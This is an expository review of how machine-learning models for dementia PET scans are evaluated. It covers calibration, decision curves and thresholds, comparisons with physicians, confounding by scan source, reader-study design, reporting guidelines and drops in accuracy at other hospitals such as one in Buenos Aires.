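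In *Pairwise External Validation of Plasma Biomarker–Based Machine Learning Models*, Zandi (2026) measured such a change in a much larger group. The models used blood tests, demographic data and a genetic risk factor to predict whether a person's amyloid PET scan would be positive. Zandi trained them on ADNI and applied them to 822 older people without symptoms from the A4 prevention trial. The AUC fell only from 0.92 to 0.87, but the negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, fell from 83 to 64 percent. The published rates imply that the best model classified 446 people as negative, 159 of whom had amyloid.

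Much of that fall has a simple cause. Amyloid was more common in A4 (62 percent of participants, against 47 percent in ADNI), and a negative result is less reliable when more people have the condition. With the same sensitivity and specificity at ADNI's rate, the negative predictive value would have been 77 percent. But the model's probabilities were also too low. The calibration intercept, which compares predicted with actual odds on a logarithmic scale, was 0.96, so the actual odds were about 2.6 times the predicted ones. Someone to whom the model gave a 40 percent probability of amyloid really had about a 63 percent chance. (Zandi's text describes the predictions as shifted upwards, but by the definition that Van Calster and colleagues give, a positive intercept means they were too low.)

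A hospital can often correct this by recalibrating the model, fitting an adjustment to the scores of local patients whose outcomes it knows. The usual adjustments keep patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change. Recalibration is difficult for predicting Alzheimer's disease because the outcomes take years to arrive, and seven cases are far too few to fit an adjustment. Calibration alone also does not make a model useful. A program that gave each of the 40 hospital patients a 17.5 percent probability of Alzheimer's disease would be perfectly calibrated for that group but would not help a doctor distinguish between them.

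### How often a positive reading is correct

If p is the share of patients who have the disease, the positive predictive value is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The table applies the 2018 hospital results to 1,000 patients, first at a disease rate of 5 percent, as in a broad screening programme, and then at 50 percent.

| | Network, 5% | Physicians, 5% | Network, 50% | Physicians, 50% |
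|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 50 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 500 of 500 | 286 of 500 |
| Cases missed | 0 | 21 | 0 | 214 |
| False alarms | 173 | 86 | 91 | 45 |
| Positive readings that are correct | 22% | 25% | 85% | 86% |

At 5 percent, more than three-quarters of the positive readings are wrong, whoever makes them. At 50 percent, only about one in seven is.

The physicians' positive readings are slightly more reliable than the network's at any disease rate. A positive reading multiplies the odds of disease by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. This ratio is 6.3 for the physicians and 5.5 for the network. The network's negative readings are more reliable than the physicians'. At a disease rate of 50 percent, about a third of the people the physicians cleared would have the disease.

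These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as the disease rate changes. The network's results give reason to doubt that. People found through screening would also probably have fainter signs of disease than patients referred by a neurologist.

### When the extra false alarms are worth it

Suppose a miss is C times as costly as a false alarm, where "cost" covers any kind of harm. Using the network instead of the physicians raises sensitivity by 0.43 (from 4/7 to 7/7) and lowers specificity by 0.09 (from 30/33 to 27/33). The network is therefore preferable if the misses it avoids outweigh the false alarms it adds:

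C × p × 0.43 > (1 − p) × 0.09

which simplifies to

C > 0.21 × (1 − p) ÷ p

At the study's disease rate of 17.5 percent, the network avoided three misses and added three false alarms compared with the physicians, so the break-even value is 1, meaning the two perform equally well if a miss is as bad as a false alarm. At a disease rate of 5 percent, the value is about 4, so the network would be preferable only if a miss were more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. At 50 percent, the value is 0.21, so the physicians would be preferable only if a false alarm were almost five times as bad as a miss.

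The figure of 0.21 is based on seven Alzheimer's patients. If the network's true sensitivity at the hospital were 81 percent, as on the ADNI scans, the break-even at a 5 percent disease rate would rise from 4 to about 7. At 65 percent, the lower end of the published confidence interval, it would be about 22. The physicians' sensitivity is just as uncertain. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) makes a similar calculation for American judges and a risk score, and accounts for this uncertainty by stating no preference between them where the data are inconclusive. The judges' decisions were preferable to the score's when a false positive was considered about as bad as a false negative, or worse. With seven cases, the data would be inconclusive over a very wide range of relative weights for the two errors.

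The calculation also treats every miss as equally harmful, although the physicians had labelled most of the patients they missed as having MCI. Those misses would do less harm than sending someone home with a normal result.

The break-even compares the physicians with the network at only one threshold. At a stricter threshold, with no more false alarms than the physicians had, the network would still have found more of the patients, so it would have been preferable however the two kinds of error were weighted.

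### Decision curves

A clinic can also choose to act on neither the physicians' readings nor the network's. At a 5 percent disease rate, the physicians raise about 3.0 false alarms for each case they find, and the network raises about 3.5. If a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm, neither is worth using. The physicians are the best choice only if a miss is between three and four times as bad as a false alarm.

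Decision curve analysis makes this comparison across a whole range of costs. It starts from the probability t at which a doctor and patient would be just willing to act. Someone who would act at a 10 percent probability accepts nine false alarms for each case found, since one in ten such patients has the disease. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the formal use of such thresholds in medicine to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. The analysis then computes the net benefit:

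net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. The next table applies this to the 2018 results at a 5 percent disease rate. A value of 31 is as good as finding 31 cases per 1,000 patients without a single false alarm.

| Threshold t | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Network | Physicians | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
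| 10% | 9 | 31 | 19 | −56 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 7 | 7 | −188 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −24 | −8 | −357 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these values for every reasonable t. If a model produces probabilities, t is also the cut-off applied to them, so poor calibration lowers the model's curve and can push it below the curve for acting on no one.

*CogStrat*, a set of web tools that predict which cognitively normal older people will become impaired, uses decision curves to show when PET helps. Adding FDG and amyloid PET to a person's age, education and memory scores clearly raised the net benefit, mainly at higher thresholds. At very low thresholds, the model without PET did no better than assuming everyone would become impaired. The prediction is therefore of little use to a doctor who would act on a slight suspicion, and the scan helps more when the doctor wants to be fairly sure before acting.

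A decision curve compares a model only with the alternatives plotted beside it. *Classification and prediction of Alzheimer's disease stages* reports that a model of progression from MCI to Alzheimer's disease had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at thresholds from 10 to 60 percent. In *D-SPECT combined with deep learning predicts obstructive coronary artery disease*, the model had a higher net benefit than four standard scan measurements over most of the range from 5 to 50 percent. Neither comparison includes a physician's reading. Zholshybek and colleagues did plot their two radiologists, and the program's curve was higher than both from 10 to 90 percent. But nearly half the people in that test had Alzheimer's disease, and the program assigned it an average probability of only about 26 percent, so its scores would need recalibrating before a clinic could apply a threshold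 to them.

### Who should choose the threshold

Some researchers use a formula to choose the threshold, as Zandi did by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this method because it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. Taking the most probable diagnosis is no better. Humpherys and Jones imagine a patient with chest pain for whom a model gives acid reflux and related problems a 52 percent probability and three dangerous conditions a combined 30 percent. Based on the most probable diagnosis alone, the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is 0.1 percent. Weighting the risk of each possible diagnosis by its probability gives 5.6 percent.

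Choosing a threshold requires weighing harms, and doctors weigh them differently. When ADNEX's developers consulted clinicians in several countries, the acceptable risk thresholds for extensive surgery ranged from 5 to 40 percent, which is equivalent to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 false alarms per cancer. For a PET scan, a false alarm does less harm if it leads to a second test than if it leads to a diagnosis and drug treatment.

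If the developer fixes the threshold, every hospital uses the operating point that the developer tested. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, propose including the expected harm of each error in the performance figures, which would at least make the developer's judgement visible. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposed label that would serve a similar purpose by documenting how a system handles test cases that involve competing values. But a developer does not know how common the disease is at a particular hospital or what its doctors do after a positive reading.

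In a programme described in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the clinical team picks the threshold from a table showing the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several settings. One option is to allow no more than three alerts per true case. At a 5 percent disease rate, the 2018 network would have produced 4.5 alerts per true case and the physicians 4. The team also considers whether staff can handle the alerts, which is sensible but can raise the threshold for reasons unrelated to the patient.

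A single threshold for a whole hospital still ignores differences between patients. Dominitz and Manski criticise this convention because the best threshold depends on how much a particular kind of patient stands to gain or lose. They also show that the best threshold for a correct prediction model may not be best if the model is wrong. A clinician who adjusts the threshold for each patient therefore still needs evidence that the model works on similar patients. Adjusting thresholds this way may also lead two clinicians to treat identical scans differently.

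The patient lives with the consequences of either error and has the best claim to decide how bad each would be. One person with memory problems may want the earliest possible warning to settle their affairs, while another would find a mistaken diagnosis devastating. The right cut-off on a model's raw score depends both on these values and on how common the disease is, as Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue for thresholds in general. A calibrated probability already accounts for how common the disease is, so the patient and doctor only have to decide at what probability they would act.

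Many patients will have no firm preference, so the hospital needs a default threshold. It also has to keep the model calibrated to its own population. The doctor who discusses the result with the patient should be free to depart from the default. This doctor is usually not the physician who reads the scan, so the written report has to include the model's probability. If the report lists only "Alzheimer's disease," the doctor cannot tell whether the model assigned that diagnosis a probability of 36 percent or 95 percent.

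## Later comparisons and what makes a comparison fair

The 2018 study had only seven patients with Alzheimer's disease, too few to show whether the network was really better than the physicians. In larger comparisons since then, some including other dementias, the models have usually scored higher than the physicians. In two of them the lead was 20 percentage points or more, too large to be explained by chance. But both studies withheld information that physicians normally use, and both took their test scans from the same collections as the training scans.

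### Four diagnoses from the scan alone

In *A 3D deep learning model to predict the diagnosis of dementia* (2021), Etminani, Soliman and colleagues trained a network to sort FDG PET scans into four groups: Alzheimer's disease, dementia with Lewy bodies, MCI that later progressed to Alzheimer's disease, and healthy. Unlike the 2018 network, this one processed almost the whole brain in three dimensions. They tested it on 73 scans, which four nuclear medicine physicians with 3 to 16 years of experience also read.

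The network classified 60 of the 73 scans correctly (82 percent). The four physicians scored 39, 46, 50 and 56 percent, rising with experience, and their majority vote reached 57 percent. Where there was no majority, the researchers gave partial credit, such as half a point if two of the four had chosen the correct diagnosis. Wilson's formula gives a 95 percent interval of 72 to 89 percent for the network and 46 to 69 percent for the vote, so, unlike in 2018, the intervals do not overlap.

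The network correctly labeled 20 of the 22 patients with Alzheimer's disease, 18 of the 21 with dementia with Lewy bodies and 21 of the 24 healthy people, but only one of the six patients with MCI. The physicians were correct 41 percent of the time for Alzheimer's disease, 49 percent for dementia with Lewy bodies, 57 percent for healthy people and 38 percent for MCI.

The physicians also disagreed with each other unusually often, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two readers) of 0.19. All four recognised a healthy scan as healthy in only one of 24 cases. The two specialists from the first section, who read FDG PET scans with a database of healthy people, reached a kappa of 0.62. Either these scans were exceptionally hard to read, or the physicians lacked something in the test that they normally rely on.

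The researchers had planned to use 200 scans, 50 from each group, but all four physicians read only 73 of them. A random 73 would have included about 18 scans from patients with MCI. There were only six, which would almost never happen by chance. The missing scans therefore included most of those from the MCI group, which was the hardest for both the network and the physicians, so their absence probably raised both scores.

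### Comparisons from Lille and Ljubljana

*A 3D convolutional neural network to classify subjects as Alzheimer's disease* (Rogeau, Hives and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar network, built in Lille, France, to tell apart Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy ageing. Frontotemporal dementia usually begins with changes in behaviour or language. The network classified 53 of 59 test scans correctly (89.8 percent). Two physicians and a resident read the scans separately, discussed their disagreements, and reached a consensus that was correct for 41 (69.5 percent). Their kappa was 0.61.

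Frontotemporal dementia accounts for nine of the 12 cases by which the network outscored the physicians. The network identified 18 of the 19 patients with it, while the physicians identified nine and classified seven of the other ten as healthy. For Alzheimer's disease, the network identified 15 of 20 patients and the physicians identified 14.

*Automated differential diagnosis of dementia syndromes using FDG PET and machine learning* (Perovnik, Vo and colleagues, 2022) reported a smaller gap with a simpler program. The program was a support vector machine, which finds the boundaries that best separate groups of scans, based here on average sugar uptake in 95 brain regions. It classified 206 scans from Ljubljana, Slovenia, as Alzheimer's disease, dementia with Lewy bodies, frontotemporal dementia or healthy, and was correct on 177 (86 percent). A neurologist and a nuclear medicine specialist,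 who read the scans together using clinical measurement software, were correct on 161 (78 percent).

The physicians were better than the program at recognising healthy scans. They identified all 41 healthy people and called only two of the 165 patients healthy. The published rates imply that the program missed two of the healthy people and called eight patients healthy.

The study may have favored the physicians because the doctors who made the final diagnoses knew how the scans had been read. A mistaken reading could have influenced the reference standard and then counted as correct. The researchers limited this risk by requiring other evidence, such as spinal fluid tests for Alzheimer's disease.

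### Heart and cancer scans

In heart imaging, models' reported leads over physicians are narrower. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology* describes a comparison between a model and two experienced physicians on 713 heart perfusion SPECT scans. The task was to predict which patients would soon have a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The physicians could use all the images, measurements and clinical data. The model's AUC was similar to one physician's and higher than the other's. However, the procedure was a treatment decision that the scan may have influenced.

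In another SPECT comparison, which *Artificial Intelligence Advancements in the Cardiovascular Imaging of Coronary Atherosclerosis* attributes to Arsanjani and colleagues, a model detected narrowed arteries with 87 percent accuracy, against 86 and 82 percent for two experts. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes a larger heart PET study of 1,664 patients, in which a model that combined perfusion, blood flow and coronary calcium had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for experienced clinicians. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers also validated the model at three outside sites.

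A cancer comparison shows how much the result can depend on which physician takes part. *Predicting malignant risk of ground-glass nodules using convolutional neural networks* tested a model on FDG PET/CT scans of hazy spots in the lung, some of which are cancers. The model was 85 percent accurate, against 67 percent for a resident, 75 percent for a junior physician and 78 percent for an expert. Of the 79 cases, the model classified 67 correctly and the expert 62. The model found five more of the 53 cancers than the expert did, with the same specificity.

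The paper calls the model's accuracy significantly higher than the physicians'. In the comparison with the expert, significance depends on the choice of test. If the model and the expert differed in five cases, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.06 even if the model were right in all five.

### What the physicians had to work without

In both the Lille study and the one by Etminani and colleagues, the physicians read the scans without knowing the patients' symptoms or seeing their memory tests or MRI. This is likely to matter most for the diseases they often missed. Dementia with Lewy bodies can cause visual hallucinations and the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, and frontotemporal dementia often changes a person's behaviour. A physician who knew about such symptoms would look more closely at the brain regions associated with them.

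The physicians also lacked their usual tools. Etminani and colleagues showed them the scans in a web viewer. Rogeau and colleagues used ITK-SNAP, a research program, but let the physicians view the scans at full resolution in their preferred colour scale. Neither group of physicians had the z-score maps that the European guideline recommends to support visual reading.

The list of permitted answers also handicapped the physicians. Etminani and colleagues made them choose between Alzheimer's disease and MCI due to Alzheimer's disease, two stages of one illness that differ in how well the patient functions, which a scan does not show directly. Of the physicians' 151 wrong labels, 65 were "MCI." Merging the two categories raises the physicians' average accuracy from 48 to 59 percent and the network's from 82 to 88 percent, so the forced choice explains about five of the 34 points between them.

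In Ljubljana, the physicians could also answer "inconclusive" or name another disease, while the program had to choose one of the four diagnoses. The published rates imply that the physicians gave one of these other answers for 31 scans, all of which counted as errors. When they did choose one of the four diagnoses, they were right in 161 of 175 cases, or 92 percent. The program might also have scored higher on those 175 scans, so this doesn't show that the physicians were better. But an "inconclusive" reading prompts another test, and a wrong diagnosis may not, so scoring them alike underrates the physicians.

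*Diffusion Bridge Networks Simulate Clinical-grade PET from MRI for Dementia Diagnostics* (Li, Buchert and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much physicians' scores vary between tests. In the study, a program generated artificial FDG PET images from the MRI scans of patients in Munich. Two nuclear medicine physicians sorted the artificial images into Alzheimer's disease, the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, and healthy. They were right 84.7 percent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.83. Two neuroradiologists who read the original MRI scans were right 75 percent of the time.

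The Lille physicians scored 15 points lower than the Munich physicians on almost the same three categories, even though the Lille physicians had real PET scans and could confer. The Munich cases may have been easier, or the Munich physicians may have been better at this task. This 15-point gap between physicians is not much smaller than the 20 points by which the Lille network beat the Lille physicians.

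Defenders of scan-only tests can reply that the model had no patient history either. Giving the model and the physicians the same image is the cleanest way to find out which extracts more information from it. If the physicians had known about a patient's hallucinations, they might have answered correctly without using the scan.

This is a good reply if the claim is about images, but seeing the same image does not put the two sides in the same position. The network was tested on exactly the task it had trained for, with the same kind of input and the same permitted answers, while the physicians had trained to interpret scans alongside a history, which the test withheld. The result therefore doesn't show whether a clinic's physicians, working as they normally do, would make more errors than the network. Researchers can also make the test equal by giving both sides the history.

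### How the choice of scans can favour the model

Etminani and colleagues took all their scans of dementia with Lewy bodies from a European consortium and all their scans of Alzheimer's disease and MCI from ADNI. Only the healthy group came from both. The network could therefore have used traces left by the scanner to identify a scan's source and help classify it. A rule that labelled every European scan "Lewy bodies" and every ADNI scan "Alzheimer's" would have been right in 43 of the 73 test cases (59 percent), slightly more often than the physicians' vote.

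The network cannot have relied on this rule alone, because the test included ten healthy Europeans and it labelled none of them as having Lewy bodies. It must also have learned something about what disease looks like. But it could have detected that a scan was abnormal and then used the source to decide which disease it was. Its errors are consistent with this, because it never labelled dementia with Lewy bodies as Alzheimer's disease or the reverse, while the physicians read Lewy body scans as Alzheimer's 23 percent of the time.

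The researchers did find evidence that the network used relevant parts of the brain. They hid one small block of each scan at a time and measured how much the prediction worsened. For dementia with Lewy bodies, the posterior cingulate and the occipital cortex at the back of the brain mattered most, and low occipital uptake is a known sign of the disease. This makes it less likely that the network relied mainly on the source of the scans. The test cannot rule out some reliance, because a difference in sharpness or noise extends over the whole image and remains visible when one block is hidden.

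Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They trained a new version on patients with severe symptoms and tested it on patients with mild ones, with severity judged by a short test of memory and thinking. The AUC fell by 5 points for Alzheimer's disease and 10 for healthy people but did not change for dementia with Lewy bodies. Milder disease should be harder to see, so the model may have been recognizing the source of the Lewy body scans, which is equally visible at any stage. The healthy Europeans had no test scores, so every European scan in this experiment presumably came from a patient with Lewy bodies. The evidence is weak, however, because the AUC for MCI did not fall either.

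The Lille study has a similar problem. Its test scans came from the hospital in Lille, from ADNI and from FTLDNI, a research collection on frontotemporal dementia:

| | Lille | ADNI | FTLDNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Healthy | 0 | 17 | 3 |

No healthy person's scan came from Lille, so a network could correctly identify dementia in the Lille patients just by recognising the scanner. Choosing the most common diagnosis for each source would give 36 correct answers out of 59, or 61 percent.

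The dementia patients whom the physicians mistook for healthy had milder symptoms than those they diagnosed correctly. Rogeau and colleagues suggest that the network may detect changes too faint for the human eye, but recognising the Lille scanner would also help it classify mild cases correctly. The researchers acknowledge this problem and report some reassuring checks. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the sources, and a map of the features the network had learned showed no clear grouping by source among the dementia patients.

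The researchers also divided the collection by scan, so some people had scans in both the training set and the test set, an overlap that the 2018 study avoided. The published counts imply that there were 11 such people. Eight of them had frontotemporal dementia, out of only 18 people with that disease in the test set. When the researchers repeated the analysis with one scan per person, average accuracy was 84.1 percent, still well above the physicians' score. The repeated scans therefore cannot explain most of the lead, but this check does not address the differences between sources.

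The Ljubljana study avoided the problem of sources because all its scans came from one scanner. The program led by eight points, the smallest margin of the three dementia studies. The smaller margin has several possible explanations, because this was also the study in which the physicians had clinical software and could decline to choose, and the program was of a different type.

In all three studies, the researchers tested the model on scans from sources that had also supplied its training data. Etminani and colleagues call their test external, although it does not meet the usual definition.

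### A design that would settle the question

A fair comparison needs enough physicians as well as enough patients. The standard approach is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several physicians read the same patients' scans and the statistical analysis treats both the physicians and the patients as samples from larger groups. In simplified form, the uncertainty in the physicians' average score has three parts:

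variance = (variation between physicians ÷ R) + (variation between patients ÷ C) + (remaining variation ÷ (R × C))

Here R is the number of physicians and C is the number of patients. The part that comes from differences between physicians shrinks only with more physicians, not with more patients.

The four physicians in the study by Etminani and colleagues averaged 48 percent. Based only on the spread between them, the 95 percent interval for the average of all similar physicians is about 36 to 59 percent. With 16 physicians and the same spread, it would be about 44 to 52 percent. The network's 82 percent is far above both ranges, so having few readers does not explain its lead. Having few readers could matter a great deal for the narrower margins in Ljubljana and in heart imaging. The Ljubljana study had only one pair of physicians, who worked together, so nobody can estimate how another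 pair would have done.

Researchers should choose the number of patients based on the difference they hope to detect. Suppose a physician is right in 78 percent of cases and a model in 86 percent, as in Ljubljana. Suppose also that only the model is right in 12 percent of cases and only the physician in 4 percent. A study would then need about 190 patients to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result on McNemar's test. To detect the same difference in sensitivity for one disease, it would need about 190 patients with that disease.

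The patients should be consecutive, meaning everyone referred for the scan over some period, at a hospital that supplied no training data. This removes the link between disease and the source of the scan. It also replaces healthy volunteers with the people a memory clinic has to tell apart from dementia patients, such as those with depression or vascular disease. The physicians should have the history, the MRI and their own software. Both the physicians and the model should be able to answer "uncertain," and the researchers should set the scoring rule beforehand.

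The researchers also have to fix the model and its threshold before the test. *Artificial intelligence-powered coronary artery disease diagnosis from SPECT myocardial perfusion imaging* describes 728 models and an evaluation on 100 patients. If 728 independent models all had a true accuracy of 75 percent, the best of them would typically score about 88 percent on 100 patients by luck. The real effect would be smaller because models with the same training data make similar mistakes, but researchers would still need to test the top-scoring model on new patients.

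The reference standard should not depend on either reader. The same heart study used an expert's reading of the scan as the correct answer in one of its two tasks. This measures how well a model imitates the expert and cannot show that the model is better, because every disagreement counts as the model's error. The other task used angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. For dementia, the equivalent would be autopsy, or long follow-up by doctors who do not know what the physicians or the model concluded from the scan.

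Such a study is expensive, and a shared collection of test scans could spread the cost. *Artificial intelligence in nuclear cardiology* (Wiefels, Juárez-Orozco and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from an International Atomic Energy Agency working group, calls for reference datasets that represent patients worldwide. If such a collection included readings by many physicians, developers could compare each new model with the same physicians on the same patients, provided they kept the scans out of their training data.

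### What the guidelines ask for

The field has its own guidelines for evaluation, known as RELAINCE. Jha, Bradshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear Medicine and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote them for the Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging, a professional body. They divide evaluations into four classes:

| Class | What it examines | Which patients or data |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | Whether a method is promising, by general measures such as image similarity | May come from the same collection as the training data, without overlap |
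| Technical | How well it performs a clinical task, such as finding lesions, in controlled conditions | Should come from outside that collection |
| Clinical | Whether it improves diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decisions | Must come from outside, and represent the intended patients |
| Post-deployment | Whether it keeps working in routine use | Patients at the hospitals that use it |

Good results in one class do not guarantee good results in the next. Jha and colleagues cite a program that removed noise from simulated heart SPECT images. The resulting images scored very well on general measures, but areas of reduced blood flow were no easier to detect.

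Tests in which physicians see only the scan belong in the technical class, which deliberately excludes the patient's history and other results. The Lille study and the study by Etminani and colleagues addressed a technical question, but their test scans would meet the data requirement only for a proof of concept. Neither study supports a claim about clinical decisions under these guidelines.

Jha and colleagues also want every evaluation to end in a precise claim that states the task, the patients, the imaging method, who read the images and how the researchers measured performance. For the study by Etminani and colleagues, such a claim might be that a network assigned four diagnoses with 82 percent accuracy on 73 scans from the same collections as its training data, while the majority vote of four physicians who saw only the scans was 57 percent accurate. This is much narrower than saying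 the network outperformed physicians.

For clinical evaluation, the guidelines require a statistical plan written in advance. If the program only describes a scan, a well-designed study of existing scans can be enough, provided the readers do not know the outcomes. If it recommends a treatment, Jha and colleagues advise a prospective study in which its output affects patients' care, or a well-designed study of its use in practice.

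The main standard for what a published paper on diagnostic AI has to disclose is STARD-AI, which extends the older STARD checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's entry for *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Papers that follow it should report where the data came from, who labelled them and how, how the developers processed the images and built the model, whether they tested it externally, and whether it works fairly for different groups, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*.

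A separate checklist, QUADAS-C, helps reviewers judge whether a comparison between two tests is biased. As *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains, it covers comparisons of a model with a clinician. Reviewers check, for example, whether the model and the clinician read the same patients' scans or were randomly assigned scans, and whether each read them without access to the other's results.

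These standards address real omissions. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, notes that papers on diagnostic AI often don't explain how the researchers chose the threshold or where the data came from. But STARD-AI is long, and according to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, it lacks detailed instructions for authors and works only if journals and researchers adopt it.

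A complete report also does not make a comparison fair. Etminani and colleagues and the Lille group both published how many scans of each diagnosis came from each source, in one case years before STARD-AI and in the other more than a year before it. Readers can use those counts to calculate how well a model could have classified the scans from their source alone, but only a test on new patients can show how much the model relied on the source.

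## Performance in other hospitals and in diseases the model never saw

The dementia models in the last section were tested on scans from the same sources as their training data. A hospital that adopts such a model has its own scanner, routines and patients, some with diseases missing from the training data. Models that read FDG PET usually score lower under these conditions, sometimes much lower. Models that detect amyloid have mostly kept their accuracy, because their task is easier.

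### The 2018 architecture in Buenos Aires

Massaroli and colleagues trained three models on ADNI and applied them, without further training, to patients of FLENI, a neurological institute in Buenos Aires. The first model used the architecture and the grid of 16 slices from the 2018 study. The second was a transformer, which relates all the slices of a scan to one another, and the third was a much smaller convolutional network.

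The main experiment used one scan from each of 953 ADNI participants, and the task was to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from everyone else. The Buenos Aires patients formed two groups. In the first, 60 of 100 patients had Alzheimer's disease according to biomarkers from either spinal fluid tests for amyloid and tau or an amyloid PET scan. In the second, the labels for 594 patients came from PET alone. Of these patients, 320 had both amyloid and the typical pattern of low sugar uptake, and 274 had neither.

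| AUC | ADNI | Buenos Aires, 100 patients (biomarkers) | Buenos Aires, 594 patients (PET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 architecture | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Transformer | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Small network | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

An AUC of 0.73 means the 2018 architecture ranked 27 percent of patient pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4 percent on ADNI. The drop is too large to be due to chance. Hanley and McNeil's formula, a standard approximation, gives 95 percent intervals of 0.63 to 0.83 for the smaller group and 0.79 to 0.85 for the larger. The newer designs' AUCs fell about as much, so the architecture's age does not explain the drop either.

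### What changes between hospitals

*Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which data from a new hospital can differ from the training data. The images may look different, the diagnoses may occur in different proportions, or the same diagnosis may mean something else.

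Some scanners produce sharper images than others, and the settings of the reconstruction software also affect the image. Doyen, Mairal and colleagues (2021) note in *Effect of Point Spread Function Deconvolution in Reconstruction of Brain 18F-FDG PET* that one of these settings, a correction for blur, improves contrast and resolution in brain FDG PET. The time between injection and scan also matters because the brain continues to take up the tracer, so a scan started after 30 minutes differs slightly from one started after 60.

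ADNI evens out some of these differences among its own scanners. *A review of harmonization strategies for quantitative PET* reports that ADNI researchers scanned a brain phantom, an artificial brain filled with tracer, and worked out how much to blur the images from each scanner model so that all had a similar resolution. Scans from an ordinary hospital may not have been adjusted this way, in which case they will be sharper or noisier than the ones the network was trained on.

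Lövdal, van Veen and colleagues (2025), in *IRMA*, measured how much such differences matter, using a simpler program than a deep network. They took FDG PET scans from hospitals in Genoa, Tel Aviv and Groningen and from one ADNI scanner model. Scans began 30 to 60 minutes after injection and lasted 5 to 30 minutes. The researchers smoothed all the images to a similar level and divided each by its average uptake. The program still identified which of the four sources a healthy person's scan came from with 72 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

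Next, they trained the program to recognise Parkinson's disease from the Genoa scans, dementia with Lewy bodies from Tel Aviv and Alzheimer's disease from Groningen. The AUC was 0.94 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the same collection for testing. It was only 0.55, barely better than chance, on new patients for whom disease and hospital were no longer paired in this way. For example, the program classified 39 percent of Groningen's Lewy body patients as having Alzheimer's disease, the only disease in its training scans from Groningen.

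The researchers then identified the features that distinguished healthy people by hospital, removed them and trained the program again. The AUC fell to 0.84 in cross-validation but rose to 0.79 on the new patients. Much of the original 0.94 had therefore come from recognising which hospital a scan came from. This was a worst case, because the scans for each disease came from a different hospital, but Etminani and colleagues also took all their Lewy body scans from a separate source. The correction used scans of about 30 healthy people from each hospital, which makes it hard to apply in an ordinary clinic, where there is little reason to scan healthy people.

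### The effect of intensity scaling

Before a network processes a scan, software puts the voxel values on a standard scale:

scaled value = (voxel value − average) ÷ standard deviation

Global scaling uses the same average and standard deviation for all scans, while per-image scaling calculates them separately for each scan. If a larger dose makes all the voxel values in a scan 20 percent higher than usual, per-image scaling removes the difference because the scan's average and standard deviation also rise by 20 percent. With global scaling, the whole brain appears more active than it is, and a region with reduced uptake may look normal.

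Massaroli and colleagues tried both global and per-image scaling with the 2018 architecture. On ADNI, the AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.95 for global and 0.96 for per-image scaling. In Buenos Aires, per-image scaling raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73 in the biomarker group and from 0.68 to 0.82 in the larger group. A developer who tested only on ADNI would have had little reason to choose one method over the other.

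Per-image scaling corrects only for overall brightness and contrast. The scans from Genoa, Tel Aviv and Groningen had already been through a similar step, and the program could still tell them apart.

### Different patients and a different definition of the disease

The patients in Buenos Aires also differed from ADNI's in age. Those in the biomarker group were 43 to 90 years old, while the youngest ADNI participant was 55.

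A different disease rate does not by itself change the AUC, but a different mix of patients without the disease can lower it a great deal. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, describe a study that used smartwatches to detect Parkinson's disease. The program was 91 percent accurate when the comparison group was healthy but only 72 percent accurate when the comparison group had similar disorders. FDG PET models trained on healthy volunteers are likely to lose accuracy in the same way in a memory clinic, where many of the people without Alzheimer's disease have another condition.

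The definition of Alzheimer's disease can also differ between datasets. ADNI's labels come from doctors' clinical assessments, while the biomarker labels in Buenos Aires came from tests for amyloid and tau. Clinical and biomarker labels often disagree. *Deep learning-based amyloid PET positivity classification model in the Alzheimer's disease continuum* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used data on 963 ADNI participants. PET found no amyloid in 17 of the 142 participants with dementia, but found it in 92 of the 271 with normal cognition.

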